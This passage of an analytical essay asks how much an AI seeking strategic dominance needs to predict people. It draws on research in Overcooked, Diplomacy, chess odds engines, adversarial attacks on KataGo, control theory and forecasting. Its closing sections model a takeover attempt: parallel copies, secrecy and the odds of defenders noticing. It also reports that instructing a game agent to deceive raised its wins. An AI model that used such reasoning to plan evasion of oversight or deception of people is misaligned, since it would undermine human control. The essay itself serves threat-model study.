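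Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Others learned by playing with a simple imitation of human players. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained this imitation on roughly half of them, and used the rest to train a second imitation for testing. When paired with the second imitation, the agents trained without human data did far worse than they did with agents like themselves, and worse than the agents trained with the first imitation.

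Sixty people then played with the agents, and the difference was smaller. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in two. People apparently adapted to their partners' odd habits. In one kitchen the self-play agent used only the upper pot, so it stood waiting for soup while the human filled the lower one. In another it moved as if everyone would walk round the counter in one direction, and it kept bumping into the human until he gave way.

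Even an inaccurate model of people helped, which supports the claim that coarse prediction is often enough. But a planning agent that relied heavily on its model sometimes did worse with a bad one because it got stuck repeating the same actions. Another possible explanation for the main result is that training with an erratic partner made the agent more robust. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

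Later work gives the alternative some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent trained to cope with many different conventions for working together. In one kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents tested with 25 people to score higher than expert human partners did. But varied training partners may not cover every human preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained with a varied set of partners but still spoiled a human's tomato soup by adding onions, because those partners had all preferred onions.

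### Diplomacy with and without human data

The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with conflict. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

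DORA, an agent that learned from self-play without human data, became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues then entered it in a tournament of the seven-player game. The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each of which included one AI agent. DORA's average score was 13 per cent, slightly below an even share of one seventh, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 players who had played at least five games. It had plenty of strategic skill but had learned to play with partners who shared its conventions.

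Their own agent, Diplodocus, started from a network that imitated recorded human games. During training, it assumed that each player maximises

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u(π) is the player's expected reward from strategy π and D(π, τ) measures how far π departs from the human imitation τ. With a large λ the player behaves much like a person, and with a small one it mainly pursues the reward. Diplodocus assumed that the others had a range of values for λ, while it played with a small one itself. It thus expected people to be fairly human and fairly sensible, and chose good replies to that.

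The best version of Diplodocus averaged 27 per cent and came first, and another version averaged 26 per cent and came third. The standard errors were about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors. Players were anonymous and Diplodocus had no record of any particular opponent, so its advantage came from a model of how people in general tend to play. That is strong evidence for the value of coarse prediction in many-sided contests. Even so, 27 per cent is less than twice an even share, and experienced players often cooperate to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres, so Diplodocus was far from dominating the other players.

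### Language models among several players

Language models are trained on human writing, which gives them a rough model of how people bargain. Nothing in self-play alone would lead an agent to use English. However, recent results do not show language models dominating games with more than two sides. In *DipLLM* (2025), a model with extra training in no-press Diplomacy won 22.3 per cent of games against a pool of other AI agents, where an even share would be about 14 per cent.

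Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, let models without special training negotiate in writing. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, but negotiating did not always increase a strong player's lead. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could negotiate, and by a statistically insignificant 0.65 when they could. The researchers suggest that o3 made friends and then hesitated to take their territory. Because the opponents were all copies of one weak model, the experiment provides little evidence of how people would respond.

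*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player game based on *Risk*. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions in opposite corners of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only nearby territory and can make private, non-binding deals. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games against three AI opponents and won 41.5 per cent of them. From the same starting positions, a mix of six language models won 22.0 per cent on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human result.

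When O'Neill and colleagues stopped an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent. Telling the agent to deal with only one partner lowered the rate to 16.7 per cent, while telling it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7 per cent. Instructions to bargain harder, or to seek more military support from the other players, raised the rate almost as much. An agent in this game gains a good deal from managing its rivals, which it can't do if it plans as though they were all permanently united against it.

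### Which kind of contest a struggle for dominance resembles

Karnofsky's scenario, in which all the AIs act together against humanity, is close to a two-sided contest. If each side wants the same things and neither needs the other, the AIs could plan for the worst humans can do and would have little use for forecasts of individual people. Buterin and others expect many AI systems with different owners and aims, a situation closer to Diplomacy.

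Even when a conflict has only two parties, they may share some interests. In the war game of *Age of LLM* (2026), a win is worth 3 points and an agreed peace gives each player 1. The language models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals. Refusing made sense for any player that thought its chance of winning was above one in three. Real wars destroy things that both sides value, so an agent might do better to settle even if it expected to win. It would then have to judge whether the other side would accept a settlement and keep to it, and the minimax theorem doesn't help with that judgment.

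Strategic dominance, however, is defined as the ability to prevail over all others combined, which amounts to winning a two-sided contest against a united world. Whether an agent passes this test doesn't depend on how the others choose to act. But an agent that would pass easily already has enormous power, and it probably spent some time before that as one party among many, needing customers, suppliers or allies.

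The disagreement is therefore partly about how long that earlier period would last. If an agent could quickly and secretly reach a position where it needed nobody's cooperation, most of the struggle would look like Stratego, and a good general strategy might be enough. If it had to depend on others for years, it would need at least a coarse understanding of how they choose their partners. If it treated them all as enemies during those years, it would lose useful bargains and might persuade them to unite.

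Even a two-sided struggle would lack the fixed rules that the results in poker and Stratego depend on. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for problems with fast, accurate simulators. A worst-case planner also needs a list of the opponent's possible actions, and a real-world opponent may invent a weapon that isn't on it.

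## What predicting the opponent adds in chess and Go

Chess and Go have fixed lists of possible actions, and websites record millions of games. Researchers can therefore measure how well a program predicts people's moves, how well it plays, and whether programs that predict better also play better.

### The best predictor is not the best player

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, counted how often chess programs chose the move that a person played. They took games from Lichess, a chess site, and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Each group had about 500,000 positions after they dropped openings and moves played in a rush.

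Stockfish, the computer champion at the time, searches far ahead and scores positions by rules that human experts devised. It matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the human moves, depending partly on how deeply it searched. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. Its best version reached 46 per cent. The researchers then built Maia, with the same kind of neural network as Leela, but trained it on human games, with a separate version for each rating group. Maia looks for the most likely human move instead of the best one. Its versions matched between 46 and 52.9 per cent, and each did best on players close to the rating it had trained on.

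Maia ranks last in playing strength. Each version trained on 12 million human games and learned to copy players rated 1900 or less, including their mistakes. The same number of self-play games takes Leela from random moves to a rating of about 3000. Search, or looking ahead, is essential to Leela's strength, but adding even a little of it made Maia's forecasts 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because search finds good moves that people miss.

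The stronger versions of Stockfish generally predicted even weak players' moves better than the weaker versions did. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, that players at every level find. A program that looks only for good moves therefore correctly predicts about two in five human moves without any model of people.

Even Maia predicts nearly half of people's moves incorrectly. At 52.9 per cent accuracy, it would get five of a person's moves in a row right about 4 per cent of the time if each forecast were independent. Some of this error is unavoidable, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Maia-2* (2024), which replaces Maia's nine networks with a single model for all skill levels, faces the same limit. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict only whether a player is about to make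 a serious mistake, and it did much better than the simpler methods they compared it with. For someone trying to win, predicting mistakes may be more useful than predicting exact moves.

Stockfish also wins games without evaluating every position correctly. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences, so Black can draw by moving his king back and forth. Chess players call this a fortress, and beginners can recognise it. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, and according to the essay Leela does no better. A commenter explains that the developers keep a change only if it passes a long series of test games that Stockfish plays against itself. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them has not been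 worth the extra complexity.

The essay concludes that an AI could likewise win a struggle for control of the future without being better than people at everything. In chess, a player can clearly win despite a blind spot, provided opponents can't often steer the game towards it.

### Taking pieces away

These programs beat people from an equal start. In an odds game, the stronger side starts with pieces missing, which shows how much material its skill is worth. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a casual player, describes playing Stockfish 14 this way. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which gives him a one in 1.3 million chance of winning from an equal start.

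One player won nine games out of ten against Stockfish when it started without its queen. Counting a pawn as one point and a queen as nine, he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. He avoided risky play and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Once all the bishops and knights are exchanged, the count is 27 to 18, so his lead has grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish started without its bishops, he won two games out of four. When it started without one rook, he won only about one game in 50. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, and by the time he could use his extra one, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

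titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. According to titotal, Miles compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replies that an amateur can expect to win if he has an extra queen. He accepts that the equivalent of a queen in a war would have to be far more than 30 per cent more people, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered. But an AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity. A reader objected that discovering it early is itself a contest of intelligence, because a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was weak.

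Extra material is also worth more to stronger players. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (one title below grandmaster), around 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players give pieces away so often that they soon lose the advantage. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen, but he can now beat Stockfish with the same advantage.

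### Training an engine to expect mistakes

Ten games by one amateur are weak evidence, and Stockfish is poorly suited to odds games. It looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply, but when it starts a queen down, every move loses to best play. Suppose one move gives the opponent an easy game, which he wins 90 per cent of the time. Another loses at once to a single reply, but that reply is hard to see, and players of his strength find it 40 per cent of the time. A worst-case planner might prefer the first move because it loses more slowly, and would win 10 per cent of the time. A player who knew how often people miss such replies would choose the second and win 60 per cent of the time. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* traces Leela's unusual style in these games to the same difference between playing unexploitable moves and taking advantage of the opponent's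 weaknesses.

Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that a user can set Leela to assume its opponent is, say, 400 rating points weaker, and Leela then chooses sharper moves. This opponent model is very coarse, since it consists of a single number. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the first public bot from this work, which starts each game without a knight.

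The method worked less well with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing pieces were still on the board. So the developers trained a network specially for odds games. According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), it learned from games in which Leela, using contempt, started without a knight against a program that imitates strong human players. A comment under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies this program as Maia and adds that Leela doesn't use it during a game. Leela therefore relies on what its network learned in training about which positions tend to go wrong for such players, rather than on Maia's forecast of a person's next move.

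Leela's search method caused another problem. At each of the opponent's turns, the search tries various replies and returns most often to those that turn out best for the opponent. With enough searching, it finds the one reply that refutes a trap, and Leela gives up the trap even though a person would probably have fallen into it. According to a description of the code reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, searching more than about 20,000 positions used to make Leela weaker at knight odds. The threshold was about 10,000 at rook odds and 1,000 at queen odds, so the assumption of perfect replies did harm sooner when Leela started further behind.

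*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a way around this. For each of the opponent's turns, the search runs as usual for a set number of visits. It then freezes the mix of replies found so far and draws from it at random, so the imagined opponent keeps making mistakes however long Leela searches. Leela can look further ahead, and extra search makes it stronger again.

### Results against masters and grandmasters

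In 2024, Leela's special network played 18 unofficial games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move for each side. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Marcogio9 compares this with Komodo Dragon, another top engine, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches with grandmasters. Leela scored 83 per cent and Komodo 33, though against different opponents.

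The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played three matches against Leela in 2025. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. He drew an even faster match at queen odds. He had expected a rook to help him much more than a knight had.

Leela does less well when its opponents have time to think. Nineteen players at a Jerusalem chess club faced it on 29 November 2025 in games that gave them 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money to keep them serious. Leela moved at blitz speed on two home computers. In the 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That is the expected result for a player rated 2321. Leela's blitz games at the same odds against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters fit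 a rating of 2909.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* estimates from the difference that the longer games were worth about 600 rating points to the humans, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess. But the two sets of opponents were very different. Leela tends to perform better against stronger players, because it allows early draws that weaker players accept and stronger ones refuse. Against the nine titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490. The extra time to think clearly helped the humans, but these results don't show that it helps more at odds than in ordinary chess.

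The Jerusalem games also show how well a person has to play to win with an extra rook. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as calculated by Lichess using Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. The five people who beat it simplified into endings they could win.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. After more than 400 further games, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had succeeded, by 20 to 14. Xiong had a losing record on his first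 day and said that practice against the queen-odds bot had helped, so a person can learn the bot's habits too.

Leela's results in public games on Lichess probably overstate its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win move on to a harder handicap while those who are losing keep trying, and that many people play worse because they copy Leela's fast pace.

### How much of this comes from prediction

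The opponent model does not explain all of the improvement, some of which came from better hardware and from fixing a network error involving missing bishops. Kaufman adds that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He thinks the odds bots would play these games better than a normal engine even against conventional engines, though their advantage would be smaller than it is against bots that learned from human games. If he is right, the special network learned, in part, how to play from behind against any opponent.

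The harm from extra search is better evidence for the value of the opponent model itself, because a change of hardware can't explain it. The same network got weaker when its search assumed better replies, and stopped getting weaker once the search assumed an opponent who still made mistakes.

Engines that plan for the best reply were already far stronger than any human from an equal start, so they didn't need a model of people. When an engine started with fewer pieces, a coarse model of people seems to have made up for a good deal of missing material, at least against opponents with little time to think. How much a fine-grained model would add is unknown. Leela trained against an imitation of people in general, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela might improve by studying a particular opponent's past games.

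Odds games are probably the better comparison for strategic dominance, because an AI opposed to everybody else would presumably start with fewer resources than they have. If so, Leela's record fits better with the claim that coarse prediction is enough than with the claim that a powerful agent needs none. It also weakens titotal's example. Leela's results at queen odds correspond to a Lichess rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on how fast the game is. In games of about 15 minutes, titotal's Lichess rating is 1600. Even against a rating of 2000, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 9 per cent, whereas he won 90 per cent of his games against Stockfish.

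His more general point, that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, still holds. One commenter on the Lichess data, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat Leela on around the tenth attempt when it started without bishops or knights. It had too few pieces left to threaten much, and he could examine each of its possible moves. Pablo Restrepo, rated about 2080, drew five of 14 games at rook odds and lost the rest. In the draws he posted, he closed the position and moved his pieces back and forth, and Leela could not break through.

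### How a weak player beats KataGo

Restrepo started with an extra rook, but in Go a far weaker player has beaten a superhuman program from an equal start by predicting its moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, which in an idealised form leads to an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit.

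The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When an ordinary self-play program searches ahead, it assumes that its opponent would choose moves the way it does. The attacker instead ran KataGo's own network on each position in its search where KataGo was to move, and used the network's output as the reply. This gave it a fine-grained model of its opponent, of a kind nobody has of a person. The model left out KataGo's search. Simulating that search as well helped weaker attackers, one of which won 88 per cent of games instead of 15 per cent when KataGo searched a little. It made no difference to the strongest attacker at the low levels of search where testing was practical.

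The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring.

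The attacker otherwise plays Go very poorly, and amateurs beat it easily. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attacker. A single rating per player, such as Elo, cannot represent this cycle because it puts all players on one scale.

Fine-grained prediction was needed to find the weakness but not to use it. The attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it still predicted KataGo's replies. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He needed to know only one thing about his opponents, that programs of this type misjudge rings. Without a computer's help, he won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. He even beat the bot after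 giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to defend it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained the trick, and the original attacker eventually stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against attackers that could keep learning.

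Further training against the defended KataGo raised the old attacker's win rate from zero to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. The attacker won with a slightly different ring. A separate attacker found a new way to win, by getting KataGo to give up two stones for no gain, which revives a group that had seemed dead.

The second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but one last round of training produced an attacker that won 90 per cent of games against it. The researchers also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. A new attacker beat that program in 78 per cent of games.

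These defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it had time to search. The attacker that won 90 per cent of games won only 42 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81 per cent when that program searched little and 4 per cent when it searched more. Each defence also took little computation relative to the attack it stopped, and in the arms race the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. However, the attacker needs only one weakness, and a program that has learned to avoid one ring may still lose to the next, although a human sees at once that they are the same.

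KataGo had been in wide use for three years before the first known exploit of this weakness. A long record of beating strong opponents is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no such weaknesses, because most opponents try to play well and so never try the moves that would expose them. That gives some hope to people facing a stronger AI, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that the self-play methods behind the best poker and Stratego programs might be more robust. The Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer found no dependable way to beat Ataraxos, though he had no copy of it to train a program against.

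The attacks depend on the opponent staying the same. KataGo did not learn from its defeats while the attacker practised, whereas an AI operating freely in the world would presumably notice how it had been beaten and avoid losing the same way again. People would also need a copy of the AI to practise on. The company that built it might well have one, unless the AI had changed a lot since leaving the company's control.

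### Where the board misleads

An agent that wanted to exploit human weaknesses would also have trouble practising. Leela's odds bots had played a million games by December 2025, and losing did them no harm. Maia learned where people go wrong from 12 million games in each rating group. An AI could find plenty of examples of some human errors, such as falling for a fraudulent email. But it would find far fewer records of decisions like whether a government should shut down its own data centres, and those few come from very different circumstances.

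The material on a chessboard is also visible, and both players know from the first move that they are opponents. A person who is a rook up can plan to exchange pieces throughout the game. Outside chess, an AI might acquire money and allies before anyone thought of it as a rival, and some of its opponents' resources, unlike chess pieces, could change sides.

Other differences favour the humans, who can add to their resources during a struggle and don't have to think alone. The organisers in Jerusalem barred help from computers because a player who starts a rook ahead and asks Stockfish for every move would almost certainly win.

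## How speed, copies and resources replace foresight

A chess engine gains nothing from moving sooner, because it has to wait for its opponent's reply, and it has only one set of pieces. Outside board games, an agent could use speed to correct its mistakes before anyone reacts, copies to try many plans at once, or resources to grow until its rivals' choices make little difference. Each of these can replace some forecasting, but how much depends largely on how fast errors grow and whether the agent can recover from a failure.

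### Pinball with and without corrections

Heninger (2023) uses pinball to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. His idealised table has three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of at least 5 cm. The player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

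(2L/R) × d = 5d.

Any uncertainty about the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. It grows faster after a glancing hit, and at least tenfold if the ball strikes 60 degrees away from head-on.

An error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence with perfect equipment could not keep the ball between the disks for more than 12 bounces.

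Critics accept the calculation but reject the conclusion, because it assumes that the player launches the ball and then does nothing. Suppose instead that a camera measures the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and a magnet under the table nudges the ball back towards its planned path. If the magnet does this at every bounce, the error grows from 0.1 mm to 0.5 mm and then shrinks to 0.1 mm again, so the ball can go on bouncing for as long as the machine runs. If the magnet acts only at every fourth bounce, the error reaches 0.1 × 5^4 = 62.5 mm, or about 6 cm, and the ball is lost. (This assumes that the magnet moves the ball exactly as intended and that errors grow exactly fivefold.)

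Speed can therefore make up for poor measurement. To keep the error below 2 cm, a controller that acts at every bounce needs to measure the ball's position only to within 4 mm. One that acts at every fourth bounce needs to measure it to within about 0.03 mm, and one that acts at every twelfth needs atomic precision.

Forecasting can also make up for a weak magnet. A nudge of 0.1 mm moves the ball 12.5 mm three bounces later, so the sensitivity that ruins long forecasts also lets a small force have a large effect. But to choose the right nudge, the controller has to know where the ball would go over those three bounces without it. With a stronger magnet, the controller could wait and move the ball directly.

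### How much a controller has to know

Control theory, the study of how to steer a system while it is running, gives the minimum amount of information that such corrections require. In the simplest case, the error x changes from one step to the next according to

x_(n+1) = a × x_n + z_n − u_n,

where a is the growth factor, z_n a random disturbance and u_n the controller's correction. The data-rate theorem says that the controller must receive an average of at least log2 a bits of information per step, or the error will grow without limit. In Heninger's pinball game, that is at least log2 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce.

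The reason is that each bounce makes the range of possible positions five times as wide, and the controller's information has to narrow it again. Suppose that before each correction the controller receives one of M possible messages, each covering an equal part of the range. If the error was at most C and no disturbance is larger than B, the next error is at most

(5/M) × C + B.

With five possible messages, this bound increases by B at every bounce. With six, it settles at 6B, and with ten, at 2B. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that six is the minimum for a growth factor of 5 when the controller receives the same number of possible messages at each step. Six possible messages carry about 2.6 bits, but a controller needs an average of only log2 5 (about 2.3) bits if the number of possible messages varies from step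 to step.

Their proof also covers disturbances that are occasionally enormous. The controller normally assumes the error is within a known range, but checks this from time to time. If the error is outside that range, the controller stops making corrections and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds where the system is, then brings it back. So it doesn't need to forecast the large disturbances, as long as the system can always be brought back.

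Forecasting the ball's path for 100 bounces takes as much information as controlling it for 100 bounces, about 232 bits. But the forecaster needs all of it at the start, which would require measuring the ball's position to within 10^−71 metres, and that isn't feasible. A controller can collect the information with an ordinary camera, at about 2.3 bits per bounce.

The theorem accounts for information but not force, so it assumes that the controller can make any correction it chooses. It is also limited to linear systems, in which a large error behaves like a small one. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding a system at a point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region or bringing it back from anywhere. A pinball's motion is roughly linear while the ball stays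 close to its planned path, but not after it has missed the disk.

Nobody knows how fast errors grow in a political or military plan, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how much information a bid for dominance would require. But the theorem does refute the general claim that an agent must predict a system far ahead to control it.

### Fast enough to skip the forecast

In rock-paper-scissors, random play breaks even and a good model of the opponent does better. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand that wins without playing randomly or modelling its opponent. A camera photographs the human player's hand every 2 milliseconds. Software finds a fingertip, scans a line just behind it, and counts the changes between black and white to determine how many fingers are extended.

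A person takes about 60 milliseconds to form a sign. The robot starts moving about 30 milliseconds after the person does and finishes within another 30, so the two hands finish at almost the same time. Katsuki and colleagues say that people can't see the delay because they recognise only about 30 images a second. They claim that the robot wins 100 per cent of the time, although they report timings rather than a tally of games.

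The robot wins because its speed turns a game of simultaneous choices into one in which it chooses second. It then wins every time instead of breaking even. However, the robot has to see its opponent's hand. A player who hid his hand in a box until both had chosen would have even odds again, and so would a government that could keep its decision secret until it had carried it out.

A device known as Kapitza's pendulum doesn't even need to observe anything. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest tilt. If a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it stays upright. Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues (2025), in *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory*, analyse a pendulum of length ℓ whose pivot moves a distance A above and below its middle position, with angular frequency ω. For small, fast vibrations, the upright position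 is stable if

A × ω > √(2gℓ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The left side is the pivot's top speed. The right side is the speed of an object that has fallen a distance ℓ. A pendulum 20 cm long whose pivot moves 1 cm each way has to be shaken about 32 times a second.

The motor has no information about which way the pendulum is leaning. This is consistent with the data-rate theorem, which requires information only to correct errors that grow, because the shaking stops small tilts from growing. It is an extreme case of an agent changing a problem to avoid having to solve it. But people, unlike a pendulum, learn how a rival is controlling them and may look for a way around it.

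### When long-range forecasts lose their value

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting a decision. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in each period, such as how much a factory should produce. The best choice θ varies from period to period, and she doesn't know it in advance. She loses

½(X − θ)² + ½α × (change in X)²

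in each period, so a large sudden change costs more than several small ones. The number α measures how expensive it is to adjust. In every period she also receives new forecasts of the best choice at every future date, and how accurate they are depends on how far ahead they look.

She needs to know only the present if adjustment carries no penalty. When the penalty is large, forecasts of later periods become useful because she should start moving early. In the 2018 working paper, Millner and Heyen give the exact form of the best rule. The new X is a weighted average of the old X and the forecasts, and the weight on each forecast shrinks by a constant factor with each further period.

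Suppose α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and she discounts future losses by 5 per cent a period. The old X then gets a weight of about 58 per cent, and the estimate for the current period gets 19 per cent. The forecasts for the next three periods get 10.5, 5.7 and 3.1 per cent. Those for ten or more periods ahead together get about 0.1 per cent.

Millner and Heyen also asked how a decision-maker would divide a fixed total amount of forecasting accuracy among different distances. She would put most of it into the next one to four periods, even if the distant future was much more uncertain. Even with very high adjustment costs, she would put very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead. An analysis that ignores later updates can suggest the opposite, because it overstates the benefit of forecasting the distant future early, when later forecasts would have reduced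 the same uncertainty anyway.

An agent that can adjust easily may be able to use short-range forecasts instead of long-range ones. Its speed is more useful if it can act on new information as fast as it can process it. Learning to predict further ahead can be slow and expensive. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that five-day weather forecasts have become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of four days in about four decades.

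The same article gives farmers as an exception. They choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later if the weather is bad, so they need a reliable forecast for the whole season. In Millner and Heyen's model, there is always another chance to adjust. Losses also depend only on how far X is from the best choice, so no mistake is fatal.

The model also treats the environment as changing independently of the decision-maker's actions. Millner and Heyen say that it therefore applies less to large entities whose actions strongly affect the uncertainty they face. An agent seeking dominance would be such an entity, since its rivals would react to it. Each adjustment might also reveal something about its plans to those rivals, a drawback that α doesn't include.

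### Many attempts in place of one good guess

Copies offer another way to avoid a forecast. If an agent can't tell which of many plans will work, it can try them all. With n independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 300 independent attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. A person could also make 300 attempts, but would probably have to make them one after another.

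Karnofsky and Chan et al. both estimate that one developer could run millions of AIs at once, far more than three hundred. An agent with just 300,000 copies to spare could reach the same 95 per cent if each copy made one attempt with a one in 100,000 chance of success.

The weakness of this calculation is the word "independent". Copies of one system share its blind spots, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Every copy of that program would misjudge the same ring of stones. Suppose there is an even chance that all 300 attempts rest on the same mistaken belief and must fail. If the belief is correct, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance. Any one attempt still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is

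0.5 × (1 − 0.98^300) ≈ 0.50.

If there is a 50 per cent chance that all the copies share a mistake that would make them fail, adding a million more copies can't raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. If the chance of a shared mistake is 90 per cent, the ceiling is 10 per cent. An agent can raise the ceiling by making its copies try different approaches, but it may not know which of its beliefs are mistaken.

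Defenders who notice an attempt also break the independence. Suppose the agent tries one plan at a time, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a 5 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then block all the others, and a 94 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. However many attempts it can afford, it succeeds before anyone notices with probability

1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17 per cent.

Making all the attempts at once avoids this if they finish before the defenders can respond, and the 95 per cent figure then applies again. But discovery becomes almost certain. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that 300 attempts alert no one is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. An agent can accept discovery if a single success is enough to win, but not if it still needs secrecy afterwards.

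The formula also applies to the agent's risks. If a plan depends on 300 acts staying secret, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure is about 95 per cent. More copies help when one success is enough and failures do little harm, as when an agent tests designs in a simulator or looks for a flaw in software on its own computers, but they may hurt the agent when each copy adds another chance of being caught.

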